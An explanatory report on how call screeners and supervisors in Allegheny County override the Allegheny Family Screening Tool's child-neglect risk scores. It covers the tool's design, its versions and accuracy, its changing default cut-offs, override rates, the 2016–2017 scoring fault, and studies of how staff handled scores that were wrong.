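# Call Screener Overrides of Child-Welfare Risk Scores in Allegheny County

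## How a neglect report is screened and what the score measures

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that gives reports of possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score from 1 to 20. The county has 1.2 million inhabitants and includes Pittsburgh. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced the tool in its child-welfare hotline office in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the AFST as the first automated predictive risk model to support decisions in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool under contract to the county, which is relevant when interpreting their results.

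A hotline worker, known as the call screener, considers the score along with everything else about the report and recommends whether to investigate the family. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation. Staff often depart from what the score suggests, and people dispute whether they do so because they have information the score leaves out. Answering that question requires knowing what information a screener has when making the recommendation and what the score measures.

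### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania law divides reports about children into two types by what they allege. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must begin investigating each one within 24 hours. General protective services (GPS) reports cover the rest, mostly neglect but also problems such as truancy or a parent's drug use, which may put a child at risk without meeting the statute's definition of abuse. The county can either send a GPS report for investigation ("screen in") or close it without one ("screen out").

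The two kinds of investigation also have different consequences for the family. Allegheny County DHS (2024) explains that a CPS investigation often overlaps with police and medical inquiries and ends in a finding on whether abuse occurred, and that this finding can put a person's name in a state registry. A GPS investigation cannot lead to the registry, but it can lead to an open case and, at worst, to a court removing a child from home.

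Most reports are GPS reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists 11,751 GPS reports out of 15,768 in 2017 (about 75 percent), while its *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) gives 79 percent for the same year. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 GPS referrals from 2010 to 2019 (a referral is one report to the hotline, which may concern several children). Of these, 29 percent alleged inadequate physical care, 22 percent a caregiver's substance abuse, and 11 percent bad or missing housing. Among CPS referrals, 64 percent alleged physical maltreatment. The AFST also computes a score for CPS referrals, but the score does not affect how they are handled.

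In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls ChildLine, the state hotline, about an eight-year-old boy who comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes and says his mother sleeps all day. He has a fourteen-year-old sister and a two-year-old brother. State staff classify the report as General Protective Services (GPS) and email it to the county, which decides whether to investigate. If the teacher had described belt marks, staff would very likely have classified the report as Child Protective Services (CPS), and the county would have been required to investigate.

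A county screener now checks the account with the teacher and works out who lives in the home. The screener then looks these people up in Client View, an application that shows a person's past dealings with county services, including earlier referrals, mental-health care, drug and alcohol treatment, and homeless services. Using all this information, the screener rates the risk to the children and their present safety. The screener clicks to generate the AFST score only after making these ratings. Allegheny County DHS estimates that a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process.

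The screener takes the result to a supervisor, who makes the decision. Before a referral is screened in or out, staff can order a field screen, which is a visit to see the children. Since the tool was introduced, the rules have called for a field screen when the allegations affect a child aged three or younger, when a family reaches its fourth referral in two years without an investigation, or when a child is schooled at home or online. Staff can also order one whenever they want to know more. The invented family would get a visit because of its two-year-old. In the six years before the AFST, the county screened out 52 percent of GPS referrals, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a packet whose main report is from April 2017.

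Screeners see the score late in this sequence, after they have already formed a view. In late 2017, short of staff and overwhelmed with calls, they began sorting incoming reports as serious, possibly serious, or probably not serious before running the tool. Some reports sorted as probably not serious turned out a week or two later to have high scores. The county had no monitoring that would have caught this, and Allegheny County DHS concedes that it was lucky to notice. Some decisions from that period that conflict with the score may therefore have been made before anyone had seen it.

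If the supervisor screens the referral in, it passes to an investigator, usually from a regional office. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and must finish within 60 days. Investigators never see the score, and neither do the courts or the caseworkers who take over if the county opens a case. A high score can therefore lead to an investigation, but it cannot directly influence what the investigator concludes. Under the first version of the tool, about 9 percent of the GPS referrals that the county investigated led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

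Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners do not learn what happened to the families they recommended for investigation or for closing, except in very rare cases where a child died or nearly died. A screener could override scores for years and get almost no evidence about whether those decisions were good. If screeners do add knowledge, they probably did not acquire it by checking their past decisions against results.

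### From county records to one number

Before 2016, screeners could already look up nearly everything the model uses, but they lacked the time to read it all and guidance on how to weigh it. One screener might treat a father's recent jail stay as decisive, while another might ignore it. The county responded with the AFST, which uses the same records every time and gives them the same weights. Screeners have access to every fact it uses, as well as what they learn from talking to the teacher.

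When the screener clicked, the first version of the software pulled records on everyone named in the referral: children, parents, other adults in the home and the alleged perpetrator. In 2016 these records covered past child-welfare involvement, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, mental-health and addiction treatment, and the poverty rate of the ZIP code. The developers turned them into more than 800 variables, many counting events over the previous 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. They left out race because it barely improved the predictions, but warned that criminal-justice history and other inputs correlate with it.

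To find the weights, the developers took 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each record being one child in one referral. They fitted a regression and dropped the variables whose weights were small relative to their statistical uncertainty. Then they refitted the model on 50 random draws from the data and dropped the variables that did not hold up. This left 112 variables with a weight. The April 2017 report describes the regression as a probit, in which the predicted probability is

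P = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

where the x's are a child's variables, the b's their weights, and Φ the cumulative normal curve, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Later county documents call it a logistic regression, which does the same with a slightly different curve. The choice hardly matters for ranking children.

Choosing what to predict was the harder problem. Ideally the developers would have observed what happens to children when nobody intervenes, but no such data exist, because every child in the records had been through a screening decision. They therefore fitted two models, one for each possible decision. The placement model, trained on children whose referrals the county had screened in, estimates the chance that a child will be placed in out-of-home care within two years. The re-referral model, trained on screened-out children, estimates the chance that someone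 will report the child again within two years.

For a new referral, the software runs both models on every child because nobody has made a screening decision yet. It then converts each probability into a rank. The developers divided the predicted risks into twenty equal-sized groups, so a 20 means that the child is in the top 5 percent and a 19 means the next 5 percent. A 20 does not mean that a child has twice the risk of a child who scores 10, or that removal is likely. In a test that Allegheny County DHS published, courts had placed 36 percent of the highest-ranked 7 percent of children in foster care within two years, compared with 2 percent of the lowest-ranked quarter.

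Last, the software takes the maximum over all the children and shows the screener that one number. It makes no distinction between the alleged victim and the other children, because hotline staff had told the developers that the labels were somewhat arbitrary. For the teacher's referral, with made-up scores, the calculation might run like this:

| Child | Placement score | Re-referral score |
|---|---|---|
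| Sister, 14 | 9 | 16 |
| Boy, 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Brother, 2 | 12 | 7 |

The screener sees a score of 16. That is the sister's score, though the teacher said nothing about her, and it estimates the chance of another call if the county closes the referral, not the chance that a court will remove her. The screener isn't shown which child or which outcome the score refers to. Every later version dropped the re-referral model, so the same scores would yield 13, from the boy.

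Taking the maximum also pushes scores up in larger families, because there are more children who might score high. The scale is built so that 15 percent of child records should score 18 or more. But *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), which documents the second version, reports that 24 percent of the county's referrals had both a score that high and a child young enough to trigger the tool's default of investigation. The maximum rule probably explains most of the gap.

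The tool gives no score if the county has nothing on a family beyond names, ages and addresses. The screener then works as they did before the tool was introduced. In April 2017 this applied to about one referral in ten.

### The versions and their accuracy

The original model ran from August 2016 to November 2018, and for part of that time a software fault fed it wrong inputs. The second version then replaced it, with a different target, data and method. It dropped the re-referral model because high scores often reflected custody disputes and other quarrels that lead to repeated calls, and because Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage. Screeners had also found that high-scoring families did not seem to need investigating. The second version added birth records and dropped public benefits and most behavioural-health variables because their definitions had drifted.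 It used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.

For the first two years, the score used no information about what the caller alleged. Trainers told staff in 2016 that the score summarized a family's history and that judging the current complaint was the screener's job. A screener who overrode a high score in those years because the complaint was trivial was therefore using information the model did not have. The second version added the allegations at the screeners' request.

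The county refitted the model in January 2019 after the available data changed, and a third version followed in July 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues still call that version the most recent in their 2026 paper.

The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

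| Version | In use from | Event predicted within two years | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | August 2016 | Removal if screened in; re-referral if screened out | Removal 0.76, re-referral 0.72 (April 2017); removal corrected to 0.70 (April 2019) |
| Second | Late 2018 | Removal if screened in | 0.76 (April 2019) |
| Third | July 2019 | Removal if screened in | No figure on the county's 2026 page |

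The 2017 figure in the table is too high, which makes the second version look like no improvement. The developers had fitted the model on one part of the data and tested it on another, but some siblings were split between the two parts, so the test partly covered families used to fit the model. For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues kept all the children on a referral in the same part. With an AUC of 0.76, the model still ranks the pair wrongly about one time in four. It did slightly worse for Black children (0.74) than for others (0.77).

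The developers also checked the second version against hospital records, to see whether it tracks injury in addition to the actions of courts and agencies. Children with a high-risk referral had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital encounter for an abusive injury. As a comparison, the developers tested cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict. Across all children the link was weak enough to be chance, but among non-Black children the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high, with a confidence interval well above 1. That result may be chance due to small numbers, but it makes confidence in the hospital check harder to justify. The developers' table does not fully support their conclusion that the score identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injury.

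As of 2026, Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The technical definition is narrower. The current model estimates the chance that a court will order each child's removal from home within two years if the county screens in the referral. This target excludes harm that never reaches a court and includes removals that the court should have refused, which is one reason critics object to using removal as the target.

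### Names for the mistakes

In research on how people use such systems, automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It causes an error of omission when a person fails to act because the system raised no warning. For example, the teacher's referral might get a 3 because the mother's records failed to load, and the screener might recommend closing it despite having read about her two overdoses in Client View. An error of commission occurs when a person acts because the system wrongly raised a warning. The screener might send an investigator to a family over an untidy garden because a stranger's jail record produced a 19 and nobody checked the reason for the score.

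Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use a system's output even where it would improve the decision, often after seeing the system err. For example, a screener might see one absurd score and ignore all scores from then on. The county worried more that screeners would trust the scores too much than too little. Its three-hour training before the launch warned staff about confirmation bias and about placing high confidence in the scores.

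A single decision against the score rarely shows why the screener made it. The screener may have had better information, may distrust the tool on principle, or may not have given the number much thought. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to examine their reasons. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they attributed this to the algorithm's reliance on old history and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. But they showed no sign of opposing algorithms on principle, so frequent disagreement with a score is poor evidence of aversion to algorithms.

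## What counts as an override and which rules govern it

The tool makes no recommendation for about two-thirds of the children reported to the hotline, so staff decisions about them don't count as overrides, even when staff disagree with the score.

An override is a discretionary decision against the tool's default, or against what the score plainly indicates, by staff who have seen the score or the label that replaces it. This excludes any decision that staff made before running the tool, as may have happened in late 2017. It also excludes investigations required by a county rule, which since July 1, 2019 has sent nearly every new referral about a family with an open case or investigation to a full investigation. If such a family has a low score, the investigation doesn't show what the screener thought of the score, because the rule required it.

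### Four kinds of decision

The clearest override occurs when a supervisor screens out a referral labeled high-risk. The software defaults such referrals to investigation, so the supervisor must lift the default and justify doing so in writing. The reverse occurs when a supervisor decides to investigate a referral labeled low-risk, which the software defaults to closing.

All other scored referrals come with a number on a bar running from green (1) to red (20), and no default. A supervisor who closes a referral scored 17 or investigates one scored 2 departs from the score but breaks no rule. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) explains that the display groups scores of 1 to 9 as low, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high. These groups reflect how often children with each score later went into placement, and the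 county attaches no policy to them. Closing a high-scoring referral or investigating a low-scoring one can therefore reasonably be read as going against what the score "plainly suggests". It is weaker evidence of disagreement than lifting a default, though, because a supervisor can accept that a 16 means above-average risk and still find the complaint too slight to investigate.

The county usually makes no recommendation for scores between 10 and 14, so a screener who closes a referral with a score of 13 has usually not overridden the tool.

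In all these cases the supervisor makes the final decision, so "screener override" is shorthand for a decision the screener and supervisor make together. We can tell from a lifted default that a supervisor approved the change, but not who first proposed it.

The number of overrides can change with the rules even if staff think the same way, as the invented family from the teacher's call shows. Under the later versions of the tool, the family's score was 13, which came from the eight-year-old boy, and neither decision would have been an override. If the boy had scored 12 and his two-year-old brother had lived elsewhere and not been on the referral, an investigation in September 2019 would still have been an ordinary judgment call. By November 2019, the same referral would have been labeled low-risk, and a supervisor would have had to lift a default before anyone could investigate. If the boy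 had also been six instead of eight, the referral would not have had that label even in November.

### How the cut-offs changed

| In force | Default: investigate | Default: close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | "Mandatory" flag for placement scores of 18 or more | None |
| November 29, 2018 to October 25, 2019 | Score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under an age limit of about 16 | Score of 1 to 10, all children 12 or older |
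| From October 26, 2019 | Unchanged | Score of 1 to 12, all children 7 or older |

The last row still matched the county's practice in April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the rules in a summary of research on such tools.

The mandatory flag never compelled an investigation, which is why Allegheny County DHS puts "mandatory" in quotation marks. DHS chose the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. Only the placement model could trigger the flag, but the screen showed the higher of the placement and re-referral scores. A screener in 2017 could therefore see a 20 with no flag if the 20 came from the re-referral model, which predicted further calls. Counting every closed referral with a displayed score of 18 or more as an override of the flag would overstate how many flags supervisors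 lifted.

The age limit in the high-risk protocol is unclear. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince put it at 16 or under, as do Vaithianathan and colleagues in their definition of the protocol. But the message that screeners see refers to children under 16, as do the county's own descriptions from 2019 and 2024. Closing a referral about a single sixteen-year-old with a score of 19 therefore overrides a default under the first limit but not the second. The ambiguity affects few families, but they belong to a group that screeners often decline to investigate.

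Since late 2018, the screen has shown the label instead of the number. Staff who see "High-Risk Protocol" can't tell whether the family scored 18 or 20, so they can't reserve their overrides for families just above the threshold.

The October 2019 change mostly affected the low-risk protocol. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimated in April 2019 that this protocol would cover 4 percent of referrals. After the county widened the rule, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that it covered 9 percent of children's records, while the high-risk share had hardly changed, at 25 percent. The same update ended the required field screen for families reaching a fourth uninvestigated referral in two years, which had been one of the occasions when staff had to see the children before closing a referral.

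### How often staff override the defaults

The county's published figures cover periods of a year or more and do not form a yearly series.

| Period | Default | Overridden | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to November 2018 | Mandatory flag: investigate | 39% | Referrals |
| From October 27, 2019 | High-risk protocol: investigate | 18% | Children, per episode |
| From October 27, 2019 | Low-risk protocol: close | 19% | Children, per episode |

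The first row comes from Allegheny County DHS, which reports that staff investigated 61 percent of flagged referrals and so overrode 39 percent. In the tool's first full year, they investigated 63 percent and overrode 37 percent. The county's 2024 summary, citing Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), puts the early override rate much lower, at about a quarter. The 39 percent figure is the better guide to the first version as a whole because it covers two full years, but it includes months when the scoring fault made some flags wrong.

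Under the first version, the investigation rate rose only modestly with the score. Staff investigated 31 percent of referrals with a low score, 42 percent of those with a medium score and 47 percent of those with a high score and no flag. Supervisors therefore closed more than half of the unflagged high-scoring referrals.

The lower rows come from screen-in rates in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. They suggest that overrides of the high-risk default fell by half, but the two periods are not directly comparable. The later count treats all referrals about a child within 14 days of each other as one episode and counts each child in a family separately. It also includes referrals of families with open cases, which made up 15 percent of the records and which the county now investigates almost automatically.

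If open cases made up the same 15 percent of the high-risk group, and staff investigated all of them, the override rate among the remaining children would be roughly 21 percent instead of 18. Under the same assumption, the low-risk rate would fall from 19 percent to about 5. Families with open cases are probably rarer among low scorers, so 5 percent is likely too low. Even so, the 19 percent figure is a poor measure of how often screeners chose to investigate against the tool's advice.

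Override rates also need a baseline. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the later model to children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, when staff had no scores. Staff had investigated 51 percent of the children the model would have labeled high-risk and 31 percent of those it would have labeled low-risk. If the defaults had not influenced staff, the override rates would therefore have been about 49 percent for the high-risk label and 31 percent for the low-risk one. Compared with that 49 percent, the 39 percent override rate under the mandatory flag seems much weaker evidence that staff followed the tool, even allowing for the difference in units.

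By April 2019 the county had concluded that its defaults, which it calls "nudges", had only minimally increased agreement with the model. That conclusion was mainly about the mandatory flag, because the newer protocols were less than five months old. The later evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggests otherwise. After adjusting for age, race, earlier referrals, open cases and other differences, they found that the chance of investigation had risen by 21 percentage points for children with the high-risk label. For children with a high score but no label, it had fallen by about one point, which could be due to chance.

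Such a sharp break at the protocol's cutoff is good evidence that the label and its default affect decisions in a way that the score alone doesn't. It is not proof, because the labelled children also had the highest scores, the county changed several other policies between the two periods, and the pandemic began partway through the second. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from these changes.

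### Similar tools and the 2026 federal grants

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe) as users of similar decision aids. Staff in Colorado treat the score as one source of information among several. The county's summary cites a working paper by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2023), who found that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. Supporters of discretion would hope for this result, and the Colorado trials address whether it leads to better decisions.

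Many other agencies use manual forms. About two-thirds of states have a version of Structured Decision Making, in which a worker answers set questions that determine a risk level. Some of these questions call for subjective judgment, so a worker who disagrees with the likely result can change it by answering them differently. Allegheny County's screeners cannot alter a score by hand, so their disagreement shows up as an override. An agency with a manual form could therefore have a low override rate even if its workers disagreed with the results as much as Allegheny County's screeners do.

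Oregon's Department of Human Services withdrew its own hotline algorithm, the Safety at Screening Tool, in 2022 after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California's Department of Social Services also abandoned a planned predictive tool, partly over racial equity. A rule about who may override a score addresses these concerns only if the overrides reduce the disparity.

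The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child-welfare funding, is now paying for more such tools. It announced the money in May 2026 in *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026). The agency plans ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects, according to *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, so a county such as Allegheny could not apply on its own.

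The notice's list of preferred projects starts with hotline intake, where the aim is to make decisions more consistent and accurate. The list also includes investigations, staff workloads and matching children with foster homes. The notice calls professional judgment critical but prone to error when used alone, especially where turnover and caseloads are high. It says each agency should check whether its risk thresholds suit local conditions, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". It doesn't say how difficult it should be to override a score, so a grantee could copy Allegheny County's defaults or show the score without a default decision.

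The notice bars spending on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research, to the extent the law permits. This restriction may matter given Oregon's experience, though the notice does not specify whether it covers testing a model for racial disparities.

Applications closed on July 13, 2026, and the Administration for Children and Families expected projects to start on September 30. The agency archived the listing on August 12, so the listing shows planned awards but not recipients.

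### The dispute over defaults

Supporters of strong defaults point to the decisions staff made without them. Allegheny County DHS reports that before the tool, staff screened out one in four of the children the model would have screened in. They also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1 percent led to a placement within two years. Supporters argue that a family's chance of being investigated should not depend on who answers the phone, and that a default gives every supervisor the same starting point.

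The county also thinks that its staff give too much weight to the latest allegation and too little to a family's long-term risk. In 2019 it was considering a stronger approach to get screeners to agree more often with very high and very low scores. Its director, Erin Dalton, has argued that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information" (National Criminal Justice Association digest, *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*). Her argument strongly supports giving screeners a score, but it is weaker support for making the score hard to override, since the score is itself imperfect information.

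There is little evidence on screeners' consistency. An earlier evaluation of the first version of the tool followed 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after its launch. It found no sign that their individual decisions had become more consistent, but with so few people, it could have detected only a very large change. It also provides little evidence about the stronger protocols that came later.

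Screeners who want free discretion say that the score cannot reflect a family's current situation. In surveys from the tool's first months, they complained that it relied on information that needed updating and did not account for individual circumstances or likely improvement, such as when services were already helping a family. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk, but the office is small (23 screener positions in 2019), so that share is based on few people. Some screeners have since told researchers that they feel pressure to follow the tool.

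The county's original decision to leave the current allegation to the screener shows that it accepts part of this argument. The county also let supervisors lift the defaults so that the score would not have too much power.

The two positions conflict most directly in cases involving teenagers. The county attributes many overrides of the high-risk default to older children, because screeners often do not see the allegations in their cases as abuse or neglect. It counters that these children have long histories with child protection and that hospital data show an elevated risk of serious injury, including self-harm. But it also suggests that many of them need a different kind of help from what a child-welfare investigation leads to. If so, a supervisor who closes such a referral may accept the score but think an investigation is the wrong response. Counting that decision as an override makes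 it look as though the supervisor rejected the score.

I think having a default is better than having none, mainly because a supervisor must write down a reason to set it aside.

A score shown without a default leaves no such record. But a default also makes mistakes consistent, because every supervisor starts from the same false presumption when wrong inputs push a family over the cut-off.

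## The scoring fault of 2016–2017 and what screeners did

After the AFST launched in August 2016, its software miscalculated some of the model's inputs whenever screeners ran it. The score on the screen (the shown score) therefore often differed from the score that correct inputs would have produced (the assessed score), which researchers later calculated from corrected records. The errors pushed far more families below the cut-off for the mandatory flag than above it.

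Three researchers used the fault to study corrective overrides, meaning overrides of a miscalculated score or flag. Their 2020 conference paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova), mostly compared screen-in rates for correct and incorrect scores. A 2022 working paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), apparently not published in a journal, added regressions and tests for differences by race and poverty. In both papers, they point out that nobody could ethically run this study as an experiment, since it would mean feeding false scores to a working hotline.

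### How zeros got into the live score

The fault occurred mainly because the software's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher. If the mother in the hypothetical referral from the teacher had two jail bookings in the past year, a failed query would return zero bookings, and her children's scores would probably fall. The records were intact, so a screener who looked her up in Client View would still have found both bookings.

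Neither paper explains why the queries failed, but Allegheny County DHS describes a coding error that would have this effect. Information about a new call first goes into temporary tables and moves to permanent ones later. The code for some of the model's variables searched the permanent tables before the information had moved, so it found nothing and counted zero. The same search a few weeks later finds the records. The county does not say that this error was the researchers' "glitch", but the two descriptions fit closely.

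The same error would explain why testing before the launch missed the problem. The developers had checked that the county's software and their own gave the same scores for people in historical data. Those people's records were already in the permanent tables, so the software could pass this test and still fail on a call that had just come in.

The error was also hard to find after the launch. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, and the software saved too few intermediate steps for staff to trace a wrong value to its source. The county concedes that its first quality checks were insufficient to monitor the tool, and says the design should have included an automatic alert for unusual inputs.

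Changes in people's recorded roles caused some of the other mismatches. Staff may learn more about a family after a call and change, for example, who is listed as the alleged perpetrator. A score calculated later then uses different roles from the ones the live software used. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have had less effect than the zeros, but the changes mean the assessed score can include facts nobody had when the screener made the decision.

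A separate fault made the software show newborns' risk scores as 0, below the bottom of the 1-to-20 scale, for the first four months. The county fixed this at the end of November 2016. That month it also corrected missing and duplicated identification numbers, which link a person's records across county systems.

Neither the county nor the researchers have been able to reproduce the scoring fault. They can calculate the correct score for a family reported in 2015, before the tool existed, but not the score the faulty software would have shown. As a result, the studies can't compare how staff treated the families most prone to wrong scores before and after staff began seeing scores.

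That gap matters because the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues trained two statistical models to predict the difference between the shown and assessed scores from the other data on each referral. Both did substantially better than guessing, so families with wrong scores differed in some ways from families with right ones.

### How many scores and flags were wrong

Fogliato and colleagues count 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 that had a shown score and that staff were free to close. The table groups them by how the shown score compared with the assessed score.

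| Shown score | Referrals | Share | Flag due but missing | Flag shown wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% | 1,682 | 1 |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% | 53 | 33 |
| Total | 10,946 | 100% | 1,958 | 41 |

Only about one score in five was exactly right, but both papers stress that the shown score was usually close to the assessed one and still gave reasonable information about risk. In discussing the referrals that should have had a flag, Fogliato and colleagues note that only 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points.

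Missing records could make a score too high, probably because some records lowered the score. Allegheny County DHS reports that receiving public benefits reduced the score for 45 percent of families, so losing a benefits record would have raised the score for those families. Changes in recorded roles could also have moved a score in either direction.

The fault affected the mandatory flags much more than the scores. By the assessed scores, 2,849 referrals should have had a mandatory flag, and 1,958 of them (69 percent) did not. Small errors could remove a flag because it depended on a single cut-off, a placement score of 18. For example, a family might have an assessed placement score of 19 and a re-referral score of 17. If a failed query lowered the placement score to 15, the screen would show 17 instead of 19. The flag would disappear, and the supervisor would no longer need a written reason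 to close the referral.

On 223 referrals, a flag disappeared even though the shown score stayed correct. For example, the placement score could fall from 18 to 14 while a re-referral score of 19 kept the shown score the same.

Staff saw a flag on 932 referrals, and 41 of those flags (4 percent) were wrong. The fault therefore created many chances for errors of omission (missed warnings) but very few for errors of commission (false alarms).

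The county complained that its defaults had barely increased agreement with the model, but in the researchers' data the default to investigate applied to 9 percent of referrals when it should have applied to 26 percent.

### How long the fault lasted

The dates 2016–2017 cover the period the researchers studied, and the fault may have lasted longer. The county told the Associated Press, for *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), that for more than two years the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores, and that the county had since fixed the problem. The first version of the tool ran for 27 months, until November 2018, so the fault may have lasted until the county replaced that version. If so, the county's reported 39 percent override rate for the mandatory flag comes entirely from a period when the fault was active.

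In surveys from September 2016 and February 2017, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said this happened frequently. Since almost four in five scores were wrong to some degree, these answers suggest that screeners noticed only some of the errors, probably because most were small. When a score seemed inaccurate, they told a supervisor, checked the available data or contacted technology staff. The county later added a way to report surprising scores through the software.

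The county does not appear to have reported a scoring error in any later version. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), which summarizes a study of referrals up to March 2021, lists updates to the tool and the pandemic as complications but no faulty scores. As of 2026, the county's public page on the tool doesn't mention the original fault or any later one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no later errors occurred, because the county might not publicize a small one.

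### The referrals the two papers compared

Both papers use referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 to show what staff did before the tool, and referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 to show what they did with it. They leave out referrals that staff had no power to close.

De-Arteaga and colleagues started with the 92.5 percent of referrals in which screeners were shown a score. They removed the 19 percent in which the law required an investigation, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse, and then 19 percent of the remainder because those families already had an open investigation. This left 27,575 child records from 11,802 referrals. Fogliato and colleagues describe the same exclusions but report 10,946 referrals after the launch and 12,680 before it.

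Their screen-in rates differ considerably:

| Referrals | 2020 paper, before | 2020 paper, after | 2022 paper, before | 2022 paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 45% | About 45% | 63% | 57% |
| Due a mandatory flag | 58% | 71% | 65% | 77% |
| Not due a flag | Not given | Not given | 61% | 49% |

Part of the difference arises because the 2020 paper counts each child separately, so a family with four children appears four times, while the 2022 paper counts each referral once. The 2022 paper also dropped several hundred referrals, but that can't explain the whole gap, because dropping referrals can't increase the number screened in. The 2022 paper has 6,255 screened-in referrals after the launch, whereas 45 percent of the 2020 paper's 11,802 would be about 5,300.

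The change of unit would produce a gap in this direction if staff investigated larger families less often, or if the later paper treated a whole referral as screened in when only some of its child records were. Neither paper reconciles the figures. The county reports an overall rate of 41 percent for December 2016 to November 2018, which is closer to the 2020 paper's figure. Comparing rates within one paper is safer than comparing them between the two.

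### Whether the tool changed decisions at all

An override means little if staff ignored the score, so both papers first check whether the tool affected decisions. They use the assessed score for this because it is available for both periods.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated about the same share of referrals after the launch as before, probably because the county has a limited number of investigators. But staff investigated a larger share of the highest-risk referrals and a smaller share of those at low or moderate risk. The investigation rate for referrals that qualified for a flag rose sharply in the month of the launch and stayed high.

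Fogliato and colleagues found the same shift. Across the twenty assessed scores, the correlation between the score and the screen-in rate rose from 0.90 to 0.98. To check whether decisions were already changing, they compared 2015 with the first seven months of 2016 and found similar screen-in rates at every score. The shift also appeared among screeners who had handled at least 500 referrals in each period, so staff turnover doesn't explain it.

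But the flag cannot explain most of the rise among the highest-risk referrals. More than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had a flag did not get one, and staff investigated them about as often as those that did. Fogliato and colleagues call this surprising and suggest two reasons. Staff still saw fairly high scores for most of these referrals, and the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general.

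This seems to conflict with Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's later evidence that the high-risk label raised investigation rates when a high score alone did not. A change in the display may explain the difference. In 2017, a screener who saw no flag could still see a score of 17. From late 2018, the label replaced the number for the highest-risk families, so it was the only information about risk on the screen. Because the fault did not occur at random, the families with missing flags may also have looked more worrying in ways the score did not capture.

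### What staff did with wrong scores

Among referrals with the same displayed score, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared those whose score was too low, correct, or too high. If staff had followed that score blindly, they would have investigated all three groups equally often.

Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Of the families it investigated, the county accepted more than half in the first group for services, meaning it opened a child-welfare case, compared with 15 percent in the second.

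The second comparison is useful because investigators never see the score, but it covers only families that staff chose to investigate.

The pattern was strongest for the highest-risk families. Staff investigated referrals that should have been flagged at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low. They also investigated about 30 percent of referrals with the lowest shown scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores, which staff never saw. Their decisions therefore matched the assessed scores better than the shown ones. A screener who ignored the score and read the family's records could produce the same result, so it doesn't show that anyone recognized an error.

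The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. In most score bands, staff treated referrals with inflated scores much like correctly scored ones. They investigated referrals with inflated scores less often only in the highest band.

In the 2020 paper's best-known comparison, staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals that displayed a mandatory flag, but only 57 percent of those that displayed one in error. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff were more likely to override a false flag than a correct one, even though every override required a supervisor's approval.

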